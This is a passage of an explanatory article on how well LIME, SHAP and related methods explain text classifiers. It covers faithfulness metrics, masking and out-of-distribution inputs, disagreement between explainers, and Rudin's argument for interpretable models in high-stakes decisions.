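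DeYoung and colleagues included random word scores for comparison, without which the results would be hard to interpret. On film reviews classified by a network built on BERT, LIME clearly found words that affected the output. Its comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.093, against 0.330. On a task about medical trials, where the classifier performed poorly, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006, hardly different from random. LIME's sufficiency of −0.079 on a reading comprehension task is harder to interpret. It means that the classifier was more confident with a few selected words than with the whole text.

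### Texts the classifier never saw

One possible reason is that fragments are unlike the text the classifier was trained on. Cai and colleagues raised the same objection to LIME's random deletions. A deletion may change the probability because it removes evidence or because the remaining text is unlike the training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual statement of the problem is too weak. They say that for a finished model, the change in input clearly caused the drop, because nothing else changed. They worry about what determined the size of the drop. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains its outputs by masking. Every explanation compares a word with a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training. The output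 for the mask token therefore depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers the training started from. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but this one partly reflects those accidents.

Hase and colleagues tested how strange different kinds of removal make a text by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from test texts and measuring how much accuracy fell. They tried five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Accuracy fell relatively little when they replaced tokens with mask tokens or stopped the network from attending to them. Deleting tokens, which the LIME package does by default, was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention in one comparison. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the outputs is the closest of the five methods to SHAP's theory, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than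 the best method.

Their remedy was to add a copy of every text in a training batch, with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts.

The explanations then often scored worse. With one method, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points. Hase and colleagues argue that odd fragments can more easily push an ordinary classifier to extreme confidence, which makes it easier to find a set of words that scores well. If they are right, some of the high scores in earlier studies measured how classifiers react to fragments.

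The same study compared LIME with random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. With the same number of classifier runs as LIME, usually about 1,000, random search had better sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A more systematic search did better still. Hase and colleagues recommend this kind of search for classifiers trained on incomplete texts. For an ordinary classifier it seems risky, because the search will pick up any fragment that happens to produce a confident answer.

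Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, took the idea further by training RoBERTa classifiers with half of each batch left intact and the other half masked at random rates from 0% to 100%. They used this range because models like BERT usually learn to fill in masked words with only about 15% of a text masked, while a removal test goes up to 100%. A statistical test then checks whether the network's internal numbers for a masked text look like those for masked texts in general. This test can detect unfamiliar texts, but a text that passes may still be unfamiliar to the model.

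After that check, they mask the 10% of tokens ranked most important, recalculate the ranking, and mask another 10%, repeating until none are left. They count an explanation as faithful only if the classifier does worse than it would with random tokens masked. The recalculation matters for a review that says "great" and later "wonderful", because the second word may only become important once the first is masked. Across 16 datasets, Madsen and colleagues found that explanations made by masking words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the numbers in a token's embedding change.

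Both remedies require control over training, so they can't help someone who has to explain another company's finished classifier. An older approach deletes the important words from the training texts and trains a new classifier on what remains. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests the explanation on a different model from the one it was meant to explain.

A less demanding option is to remove words only partly. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes "soft" versions of the two measures, which set a random share of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. For soft sufficiency, an important token keeps most of its numbers and an unimportant one loses most of them. Soft comprehensiveness does the reverse. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use only the soft versions in *EvalxNLP*, a software toolkit for comparing explanations, because they consider complete removal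 inaccurate. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) lists both versions in its evaluation of hate speech classifiers. Soft removal avoids sentences with missing words, but few classifiers have been trained on embeddings with most of their numbers set to zero either.

### Why scores from different models can't be compared

If explanations of one classifier have an average comprehensiveness of 0.25 and explanations of another have 0.5, the second classifier is not necessarily easier to explain. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used two tiny models to show why comparing models this way doesn't work, and found eleven studies in leading machine learning venues that had done so.

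Two models each add up the weights of four features, all present, and output 1. The first has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Since the models are plain sums, the weights explain them exactly. Removing the first model's features one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 for the first and 0.35 for the second, so the second explanation looks better on both measures. But both explanations are exact, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on one feature.

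The highest possible comprehensiveness also varies between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT one, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for RoBERTa and poor for BERT.

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest that any ordering of the words could achieve:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

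With this correction, both tiny models get the best possible scores, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. In tests with twelve language models and eight explanation methods, normalising often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. It rarely changed how the methods ranked on a single model, so raw scores are probably fine for choosing between LIME and SHAP on one classifier. Some differences between models remained after normalising. The best method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one BERT classifier of film reviews and 0.44 on a similar RoBERTa classifier.

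Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because a text of n words has n! orderings. For texts longer than about a dozen words, the researchers searched only the most promising orderings, which took about a minute for 100 words and ten minutes for 512 tokens. News articles needed a search 200 times as wide as that for the other datasets, possibly because several words had to be removed together before the output changed.

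Normalising doesn't solve the problem with "not good". The text has only two orderings, with average drops of 0.65 and 0.40. Every surrogate in the table produces the better one, so they all get perfect normalised scores, including the two that give "good" no weight and the one that gets the label wrong.

### Which method scores best?

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), was the standard comparison for several years. They explained three types of neural network, the most advanced being BERT, on three datasets (sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets) in which people had marked the important words. To measure faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of ten points, most important first, and recorded how far the classifier's performance fell.

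Faithfulness was one of five properties they measured. The others were agreement with the words people had marked, how well the scores predicted the classifier's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. One asks whether models that process a text similarly get similar explanations, and the other asks the same about similar texts in one model. These are the averages over all five for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1:

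| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Gradient methods scored best overall, both on the average and on faithfulness alone, followed by LIME. On the long film reviews, sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores. A token's gradient has one number for each number in its embedding, and the gradient results also depend on how these are combined into a single score, a choice users rarely see. The table uses the square root of the sum of their squares. With a plain average instead, gradient times input drops from 0.796 to 0.364 on the sentence pairs.

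Atanasova and colleagues also found that high faithfulness and high agreement with people did not necessarily go together. A newer study, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (2025), tested six methods on five models, from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge. Three machine learning experts marked the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 tweets. On the reviews, LIME's agreement with the experts reached 0.97 out of 1 for the largest model, compared with 0.66 for SHAP. These scores measure plausibility. The study didn't test how removing words affects the output, so it doesn't show that LIME is more faithful.

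Another of its measures, consistency, is the extent to which two models with similar attention weights also get similar explanations. A method that displays attention weights scored 0.9999 on all five models. Such a high score was almost guaranteed, because the measure was comparing attention weights with attention weights.

Which method scores best depends on the test. LIME did well in the *ERASER* comparison, gradients did better in a 2020 study, and masking methods beat gradients once Madsen and colleagues had trained the classifier on masked texts. When Dhaini and colleagues tried their toolkit on film reviews, DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on a text with its activity on a baseline input, scored highest on faithfulness, and SHAP scored highest on plausibility. The studies also used different models, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from inputs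 unlike the training texts.

### Do explanations work backwards from the answer?

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspect that post-hoc methods have a more specific fault, which they call explanatory inversion. A method with this fault works backward from the classifier's answer and attributes it to words that are merely associated with that answer.

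The inversion score combines reliance (R) and faithfulness (F). Reliance is the correlation between changes in a word's attribution and changes in the model's output when that word is altered. Faithfulness is the average effect of altering each word, weighted by its attribution. The score is √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2), so 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst.

For text, Tan and colleagues trained TinyBERT to label a sentence positive if it contained "apple" or "banana". At test time they inserted "peach" into 95% of the positive sentences, so the word correlated with the label even though the classifier had not learned to use it. SHAP's inversion score rose from 60.9% to 70.8%, mostly because its reliance rose from 7.4% to 46%. LIME's score barely changed, from 58.0% to 58.5%. They also propose a correction that alters each word slightly, without changing the prediction, and shrinks unstable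 attributions. It lowered SHAP's score with "peach" to 61.6%.

The starting scores of around 60% are weak evidence of a problem, because even a true explanation can score nearly 50% when the model spreads its decision over several words. For the tiny model with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the exact explanation has a faithfulness of 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.3 by this formula, because no single feature changes the output very much. Its inversion score is therefore about 49%, even with zero reliance. Reliance is also questionable as a fault, since a word's attribution ought to change when its effect on the output changes.

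The rise in SHAP's score after the insertion is better evidence, because the classifier and the method stay the same. But it still depends on the classifier ignoring "peach", which training without the word doesn't guarantee, especially in the nearly empty texts that SHAP weights heavily. A direct check would be to add "peach" to both complete and mostly masked sentences and see whether the probability changes. If it does, SHAP correctly gave the word some credit.

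## How can one explanation mislead people who check it in different ways?

Suppose two people test the SHAP explanation of "not good" from the toy classifier, in which "good" has a value of 0. One deletes "good" and sees the probability of "positive" rise from 0.1 to 0.4, so she concludes that the word counted against that label. The other adds "good" to an empty text, sees the probability rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and concludes that the word counts in the label's favour. Both read the classifier's output correctly, and both have a reason to think that SHAP is wrong.

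In fact the three results answer different questions. Deleting "good" shows what it contributes to this particular text, adding it to an empty text shows what it does alone, and SHAP averages the two. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, call these the full, pure and partial effects:

| Word | Pure effect (added to nothing) | Partial effect (SHAP) | Full effect (added to the rest of the text) |
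|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| good | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

They prove that, for a given way of removing words, these effects can differ only because of interactions. The pure effect leaves out the −0.6 interaction between "not" and "good", the partial effect includes half of it, and the full effect includes all of it. For a classifier that adds up word weights, all three effects on the score would be the same, so the two users would agree.

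People check an explanation by deleting and adding words, or by comparing it with their own expectations, with the output of a second explainer, or with an explanation of a second, equally accurate model.

### Does it look right?

A reader can compare an explanation with their expectations in seconds, without access to the classifier. This can reveal absurd reasons that appear in the explanation, such as the newsgroup headers and the snow in the LIME experiments, but not bad reasons that the explanation leaves out.

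In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how explanations affect people's trust in a model. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They showed each of 41 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The explanations matched 97% to 99% of the model's decisions on test cases.

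Only 9.1% of the students who saw the actual rules and 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender trusted the model. In the two groups whose explanations left these out, 70% and 88% trusted it. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the small groups. The students' reasons also show that they were looking for the right thing, but those whose explanations left out race and gender had no way of knowing that the model used them.

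Six more students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that letting people ask their own questions helps.

### Can the reader read it?

People can compare an explanation with their expectations only if they can read it. Zia and Malik studied SHAP and LIME plots for hate speech and offensive language classifiers in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, all written from right to left. Both packages pass their labels to Matplotlib, a plotting library for Python. Matplotlib versions up to 3.10.8 drew the letters of these languages in the wrong order and didn't join the letters of Arabic script.

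For each language, the researchers drew 200 high-scoring words as plot labels and had a text recognition program read them back. They report the character error rate, the number of single-character corrections needed to recover the word divided by its length. A rate of 0 means the program read the word perfectly, and a rate near 1 means it got almost all of the word wrong. The workaround in the table is a common fix that joins and reorders the letters before Matplotlib draws them.

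| Language | Version 3.10.8, default | Version 3.10.8, workaround | Version 3.11.0, default | Version 3.11.0, workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The workaround never helped with Urdu, because it inserts ready-joined characters that the Urdu font in the test doesn't contain. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, orders and joins letters itself. Programs that still use the workaround now reorder the text twice, so upgrading makes their readable plots unreadable without any error message. Zia and Malik's software, which draws the labels separately, gets the same scores with both versions.

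These rates measure how well a recognition program reads the labels, and the researchers didn't test native speakers. Hebrew letters don't join, so a patient reader could probably decipher a backwards label. The program also reads Urdu poorly even when it is drawn correctly, so a correct label scores only around 0.35. Still, a moderator who has to justify removing an Urdu post could get a plot that is useless to her, while a colleague who moderates English posts gets a clear one. A fidelity score wouldn't reveal the problem, since the numbers behind the plot are correct.

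### What happens if the text changes?

Changing the text has the advantage of testing the classifier itself. It can show that "good" affects the classifier's output despite having a SHAP value of 0. It can also reveal a reason that an explanation omits, as when researchers changed only an applicant's religion in the loan experiment described earlier.

Deleting words one at a time misses the effect of words that can replace each other. Suppose a classifier outputs a probability of 0.9 for any review that contains "great" or "wonderful", and 0.5 for all others. If a review contains both words, deleting only one changes nothing, so a user could conclude that neither matters. But deleting both lowers the probability by 0.4. SHAP would give each word 0.2, which is a better summary in this case, although deleting a single word would not confirm it.

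As with LIME and SHAP, the result also depends on whether the user deletes the word or masks it. Swapping "good" for "bad" would compare the two words without showing what either contributes.

An altered text may also be unlike anything in the training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) studied counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different label. They call a counterfactual unjustified if every path from it to a correctly classified training example with the same label crosses inputs that the classifier labels differently. Such a counterfactual lies in an isolated region that is, in effect, an artifact of the classifier. In tests on four datasets, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby.

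These datasets consisted of numbers and categories, and a continuous path between two sentences is harder to define. Despite the finding, the check is still right about the classifier, which does change its answer in those pockets. However, a user who finds such a pocket may mistake a quirk of the classifier for something it learned from real cases.

### Does a second explainer agree?

Many professionals check one explainer against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different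 methods couldn't be compared directly.

To measure how much explanation methods disagree on text, the researchers trained a model to sort news sentences into four topics. The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. They explained its decisions on 7,600 sentences with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, the two lists had the same word in fewer than 10% of the positions.

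That measure is strict, because two lists of the same 11 words in unrelated orders would match in only one position on average, or 9%. But the lists often also contained different words. Even two closely related methods, the plain gradient and gradient times input, shared only 61% of their top words. Random sampling is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed.

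By contrast, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top regions on photographs. Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features, and a photograph divided into a few large regions has fewer features than a sentence in which each word is a feature.

In a second study, 25 academics and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on and why. In 33% of cases they cited the method's theory or how recent the method was, in 32% they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit data in tables. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of those that involved it.

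Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. Choosing the more intuitive explanation also defeats the purpose of running a second explainer, because the choice again depends on what the person expected to see.

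Agreement between two explainers doesn't prove that their explanations are correct, because both can miss the same problem. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can make a biased model look harmless in explanations from post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP.

### Do the model's own weights settle it?

When explainers disagree, people may want to look inside the model. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared LIME and SHAP with the importance scores built into several kinds of classifier. They used Yelp reviews, single sentences labelled positive or negative, and a mix of genuine and fake reviews.

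As an illustration, they list the ten most important words in a review of a burrito restaurant. The overlap between each model's own list and LIME's list for the same model varies a lot:

| Classifier | Source of its own importance scores | Words shared with LIME, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Usefulness of each word in training | 9 |
| Support vector machine | Word weights | 5 |
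| LSTM with attention | Attention weights | 5 |
| BERT | Attention weights | 1 |

BERT's own list includes the full stop, "me" and "i", while LIME's list for BERT includes "fresh", "hot" and "favorite". LIME's list looks more sensible, which makes it more plausible but not necessarily more accurate about how BERT works. These lists come from a single review, but across whole datasets the methods also agreed less on the LSTM than on the simpler models. They tended to agree less on longer texts, and comparing only the highest-ranked words didn't generally increase agreement.

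The support vector machine is the most surprising case because it only adds up word weights. Its own word list comes directly from those weights, yet LIME's list includes only half of the same words. One likely reason is that this version of the model output only a label, so the researchers gave LIME a probability of 0.999 for one label and 0.001 for the other. LIME was therefore explaining which words would flip the label, while the weights show which words move the score. LIME also used only 1,000 variants of each text, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

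### Would an equally accurate model give the same reasons?

An explanation can be faithful to one model and still reveal little about the task, because another model may do equally well in a different way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call this explanatory multiplicity in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They cite earlier research showing that models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input.

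Laugel and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest and a support vector machine trained on a small flower dataset, each of which classified 78% of the test cases correctly. The random forest had a small pocket of one label inside a region of another, while the support vector machine assigned a label to a whole corner of the map that lay far from any training data. Their test accuracy was the same, but an explainer that generates variants in those areas would find different behaviour.

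The comparison by Lai and colleagues provides some evidence from text. Their support vector machine and LSTM had similar accuracy on Yelp reviews, 92.3% and 93.9%. With LIME, the two models didn't share more important words when they gave a Yelp review the same label than when they gave it different ones, though one would expect them to. For the fake reviews, the same was true with every method.

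LIME also made different models look more alike than the models' own importance scores did. Lai and colleagues think this is because LIME uses only a model's outputs, not its internal workings. Someone who uses LIME to check whether two models rely on different features may therefore underestimate how much they differ.

In an extreme case, two models that work differently get identical explanations. Suppose we use the equal-weights surrogate for "not good" as a second classifier. It outputs 0.25 for texts with "not" and 0.75 for the others. Its labels match the toy classifier's on all four texts, so the two have the same accuracy on any test. Both also have the same SHAP values for "not good", −0.5 for "not" and 0 for "good". But only the second classifier ignores "good". In the explanations, only the base value shows any difference, at 0.6 for the toy classifier and 0.75 for the second.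 Deleting "good" distinguishes the two, because only the second classifier's output stays the same, at 0.25.

Comparing two models' explanations can show that an explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. Even when the explanations differ, each may be faithful to its own model, so the comparison can't show that either is wrong.

### Is it enough to state the question?

Some researchers reply that most of these disagreements are not faults. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods define importance differently. In their view, a disagreement tells you something about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices, such as what a missing feature means and how to alter the input. They propose a ten-item checklist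 for reporting those choices along with the results.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes methods like LIME and SHAP by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to watch, and how to summarise the effects. The two people checking "not good" differ in how they summarise the effects. The support vector machine's word weights and LIME's scores differ in the output they explain, since the weights relate to the model's score and LIME's scores relate to its label.

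Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, make a similar case for neural networks. They simulated data in which one feature, with an average value of 2, adds its own value to the outcome. The feature contributes 2 on average when compared with a baseline of zero, but nothing on average when compared with its own average. Both answers are right, but a user who sees only one may call the feature important or irrelevant, depending on which one they see.

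For "not good", stating the question works well, because nobody has to choose between the effect of "good" on its own and its effect after "not". Herbinger and colleagues go further and divide the inputs into regions where interactions are as small as possible. In this example, separating texts with "not" from texts without it is enough. "Good" has only one effect within each region, so its pure, partial and full effects agree. In ordinary language, thousands of words might define such regions, and people could follow the result only if there were few regions.

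Stating the question also makes a second explainer more useful. If two methods are meant to estimate the same Shapley values with the same baseline for absent words, they should agree. A large difference between their results means at least one needs more samples or contains an error.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explainers agree more. This spares users some confusion, but agreement is then weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because the model was trained to produce it. If the explainers disagree because of interactions between words, the training may also discourage the model from learning those interactions, which a text classifier needs to handle negation.

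The reply is convincing about the mathematics, but it leaves users to work out which explanation they need. Someone who asks why their comment was removed hasn't specified a baseline or a way to average. If they want to know which word to delete, they need the full effect of deleting each word. A moderator who wants to know whether the classifier penalises a dialect word in general needs its effect across many texts. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed already knew that different methods' numbers weren't comparable, but they still wanted the top features to match.

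Telling people what an explanation means may not protect them from a misleading one either. Lakkaraju and Bastani told the law students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, yet most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model. But this general warning didn't say that the model might use features missing from the explanation, and a more specific one might have worked better.

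Stating the question also doesn't help when equally accurate models base their predictions on different things. A rejected job applicant could ask exactly how much deleting one sentence from their resume would change the probability of an interview, and get a correct answer. After the company retrains its classifier, the correct answer could change, even if the new classifier is no more accurate than the old one.

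## Why does Cynthia Rudin argue against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, people should give up explaining black boxes and use models that need no separate explanation. Researchers who worry about misleading explanations usually try instead to improve them or to state more clearly what they mean. The paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, is mostly about bail, parole, medicine and credit, where models work on tables of facts such as a person's age and number of past offences. It hardly discusses text.

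### The argument

Rudin doesn't number her steps, and the first is only implied, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People should not base a high-stakes decision on a model unless they can find out how it reached its output.
2. Nobody can follow a black box directly, so anyone who uses one has to rely on a separate explanation of it.
3. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use it in place of the black box. So as long as they need the black box, the explanation is wrong somewhere.
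4. People don't know where it is wrong, so they can't trust it in any particular case, and they can't trust the black box either.
5. An inherently explainable model doesn't have this problem, because its explanation is what it computes.
6. With enough effort, somebody can usually build such a model that is about as accurate as the black box.
7. People should therefore use the inherently explainable model.

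Step 6 is an empirical claim, and results from bail and credit data can't show whether it holds for text. Steps 3 and 4 are mostly a matter of logic, so the toy classifier for "not good" is enough to test them.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong somewhere?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. Step 3 is hard to dispute for a global surrogate, because a short list of word weights that gave every possible text the same probability as BERT would make BERT unnecessary.

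Many explanations don't attempt this, and they can be incomplete without being false. For example, adding "good" to "not" lowers the toy classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.3. That statement is exactly true, but nobody could use it in place of the classifier, because it leaves out what happens to texts without "not".

The same goes for counterfactual explanations. Rudin gives the example of a rejected borrower who learns that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by running the model again with the lower debt. If the model approves the loan, the statement is true, however complicated the model is. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for other reasons. The smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and a counterfactual doesn't help anyone take account of facts that the model doesn't have.

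Local surrogates are also a problem for step 3. Even if every LIME surrogate matched the classifier perfectly near the text it explains, people would still need the classifier to build a surrogate for the next text.

In support of step 4, Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and argues that nobody can trust explanations if a tenth of them are incorrect. But a user who has both outputs can see when they disagree and discard the explanation. With LIME's default surrogate for "not good", the mismatch would be obvious. The more dangerous cases are among the 90%, where the surrogate may match the black box's output for the wrong reason without anyone noticing.

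People might also trust a model despite distrusting its explanations, because it has a long record of being right, as doctors trust some drugs without knowing how they work. Rudin's best answer to this objection is a case from medicine. Researchers found that their neural network for chest x-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of x-ray machine, not what is wrong with the patient. Such a model can have a good record at one hospital and lose much of its accuracy when the hospital buys new equipment.

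Explanations don't have to be wrong, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. A true but partial explanation can't show that a factor played no part in the decision. A job applicant who suspects that her religion counted against her can look for it in a complete list of weights. If the company sends her only the five most important words, she can't rule out that a word about her religion ranked lower. A company can also choose, from the many true statements about any black box, the ones that make the company look best. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment mostly trusted a biased model when its explanation left out race and gender.

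### The right score for the wrong reason

Rudin also argues that a surrogate can be unfaithful even when its outputs match the black box's, because it can use different features, as in the earlier example of postcodes and schools. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race affected the score in this model even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

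An invented score shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else, and somebody fits a linear surrogate to the scores of four people:

| Person | Group | Age | Score | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | A | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The score doesn't use the group, but the surrogate is 11 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 points for anyone in group A. It matches all four scores exactly, so its R² is 1, and a reader would wrongly conclude that being in group A adds 3 points to a person's score. The score drops suddenly at age 25, which a straight line can't follow, so the surrogate uses the group to make up the difference. A 20-year-old from group B would expose the mistake, because the score would be 8 and the surrogate would output 5.

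COMPAS could still be biased, because a score that ignores race can treat racial groups very differently if it relies on facts correlated with race. Rudin argues only that a surrogate's weights are poor evidence of which inputs a black box uses. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's numbers would then stay the same, but they would no longer be presented as evidence of what COMPAS computes.

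COMPAS is also an odd example of a black box. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging from its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The case is therefore a strong argument against secrecy, but it has little bearing on networks that nobody could understand even if every parameter were public.

### Missing details, outside facts and typing errors

An explanation can also identify the right inputs but leave out how the model uses them. Rudin illustrates this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that matter to a network. Her map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as her map for "transverse flute". She adds that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, so readers don't find out that the map for a wrong label would have looked just as convincing.

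Word highlights have the same weakness if they show only how important each word is. Highlighting "not" and "good" could explain the label "positive" as well as "negative". SHAP values avoid this problem because they have signs, and with two labels, each word's value for one label is its value for the other with the sign reversed. But they still don't show that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

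Judges often have to combine a score with facts that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. They could learn it from a list of the inputs, even if the rest of the model stayed secret. But they still wouldn't know how far to adjust the score, which is easier to work out when a model shows how many points each fact is worth. A moderator has the same difficulty with a toxicity classifier. She may know that a comment quotes an insult to complain about it, but if the classifier only outputs 0.8, she can't tell how much of that comes from the quoted words.

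Rudin's last complaint is that black boxes make the whole procedure more complicated, which invites human error. Somebody has to enter more than 130 items to calculate a COMPAS score. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, independently of the others, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of forms would have an error, and two people in identical situations could get different bail decisions because of a typing error. With only three inputs, such as age, sex and number of past offences, about 3% would.

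The calculation is right, but its result depends on the number of inputs, so a fully published model with 130 inputs would have just as many errors. A single error may also matter less in a score that adds up 130 items than in one that depends on three. The advantage of a published model is that the defendant can find the error and show what it changed. Hardly any of this favours explainable-by-design models for text, since a 130-word text with a 1% error rate per word has the same 73% chance of at least one misspelling whichever kind of classifier is used.

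People who explain a black box also have two models to troubleshoot, and the fault may be in the explainer. The plotting software caused the unreadable Arabic and Urdu plots described earlier, and the classifiers were unaffected. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a fault caught during the development of its own software. An automatic test added since then runs LIME on a black box whose output is known to rise with a certain feature and checks that LIME gives that feature a positive weight.

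### Can a false explanation still help people understand?

Some philosophers accept that surrogates are false and defend them anyway. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the view he opposes the rationalization objection, and sets it out as an argument:

- An explanation model doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
- It doesn't match the black box's outputs perfectly.
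- If both of these are true, it probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
- Therefore, such explanations don't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Some critics make a stronger claim. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that have both faults.

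His main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law assumes that the molecules don't interact, although they do. A more complicated equation accounts for the interactions and is more accurate, but a student who learns only the simple law still understands gases better than before. Biologists go further when they explain why vampire bats feed blood to unsuccessful hunters, using a model that assumes the bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

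According to Fleisher, LIME's falsehoods serve the same purposes. Pretending that a network adds up word weights makes its behaviour simple enough to follow. Giving most words a weight of zero shows the reader that those words make no important difference, just as the gas law shows a student that the forces between molecules can be ignored. Because the surrogate ignores most of what the network does, it draws attention to the few patterns that matter for one decision.

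The comparison with the gas law is a good one, but it depends on the omitted interactions being negligible, which may not be true for LIME. The forces between molecules are negligible wherever people use the gas law, and physicists know when they stop being negligible. LIME and SHAP leave out interactions between words whether or not they are negligible. In "not good" the interaction is the largest effect, yet LIME's measure of fit on that example was near-perfect. The defence therefore works best where somebody has checked that the omitted interactions are small near the text in question.

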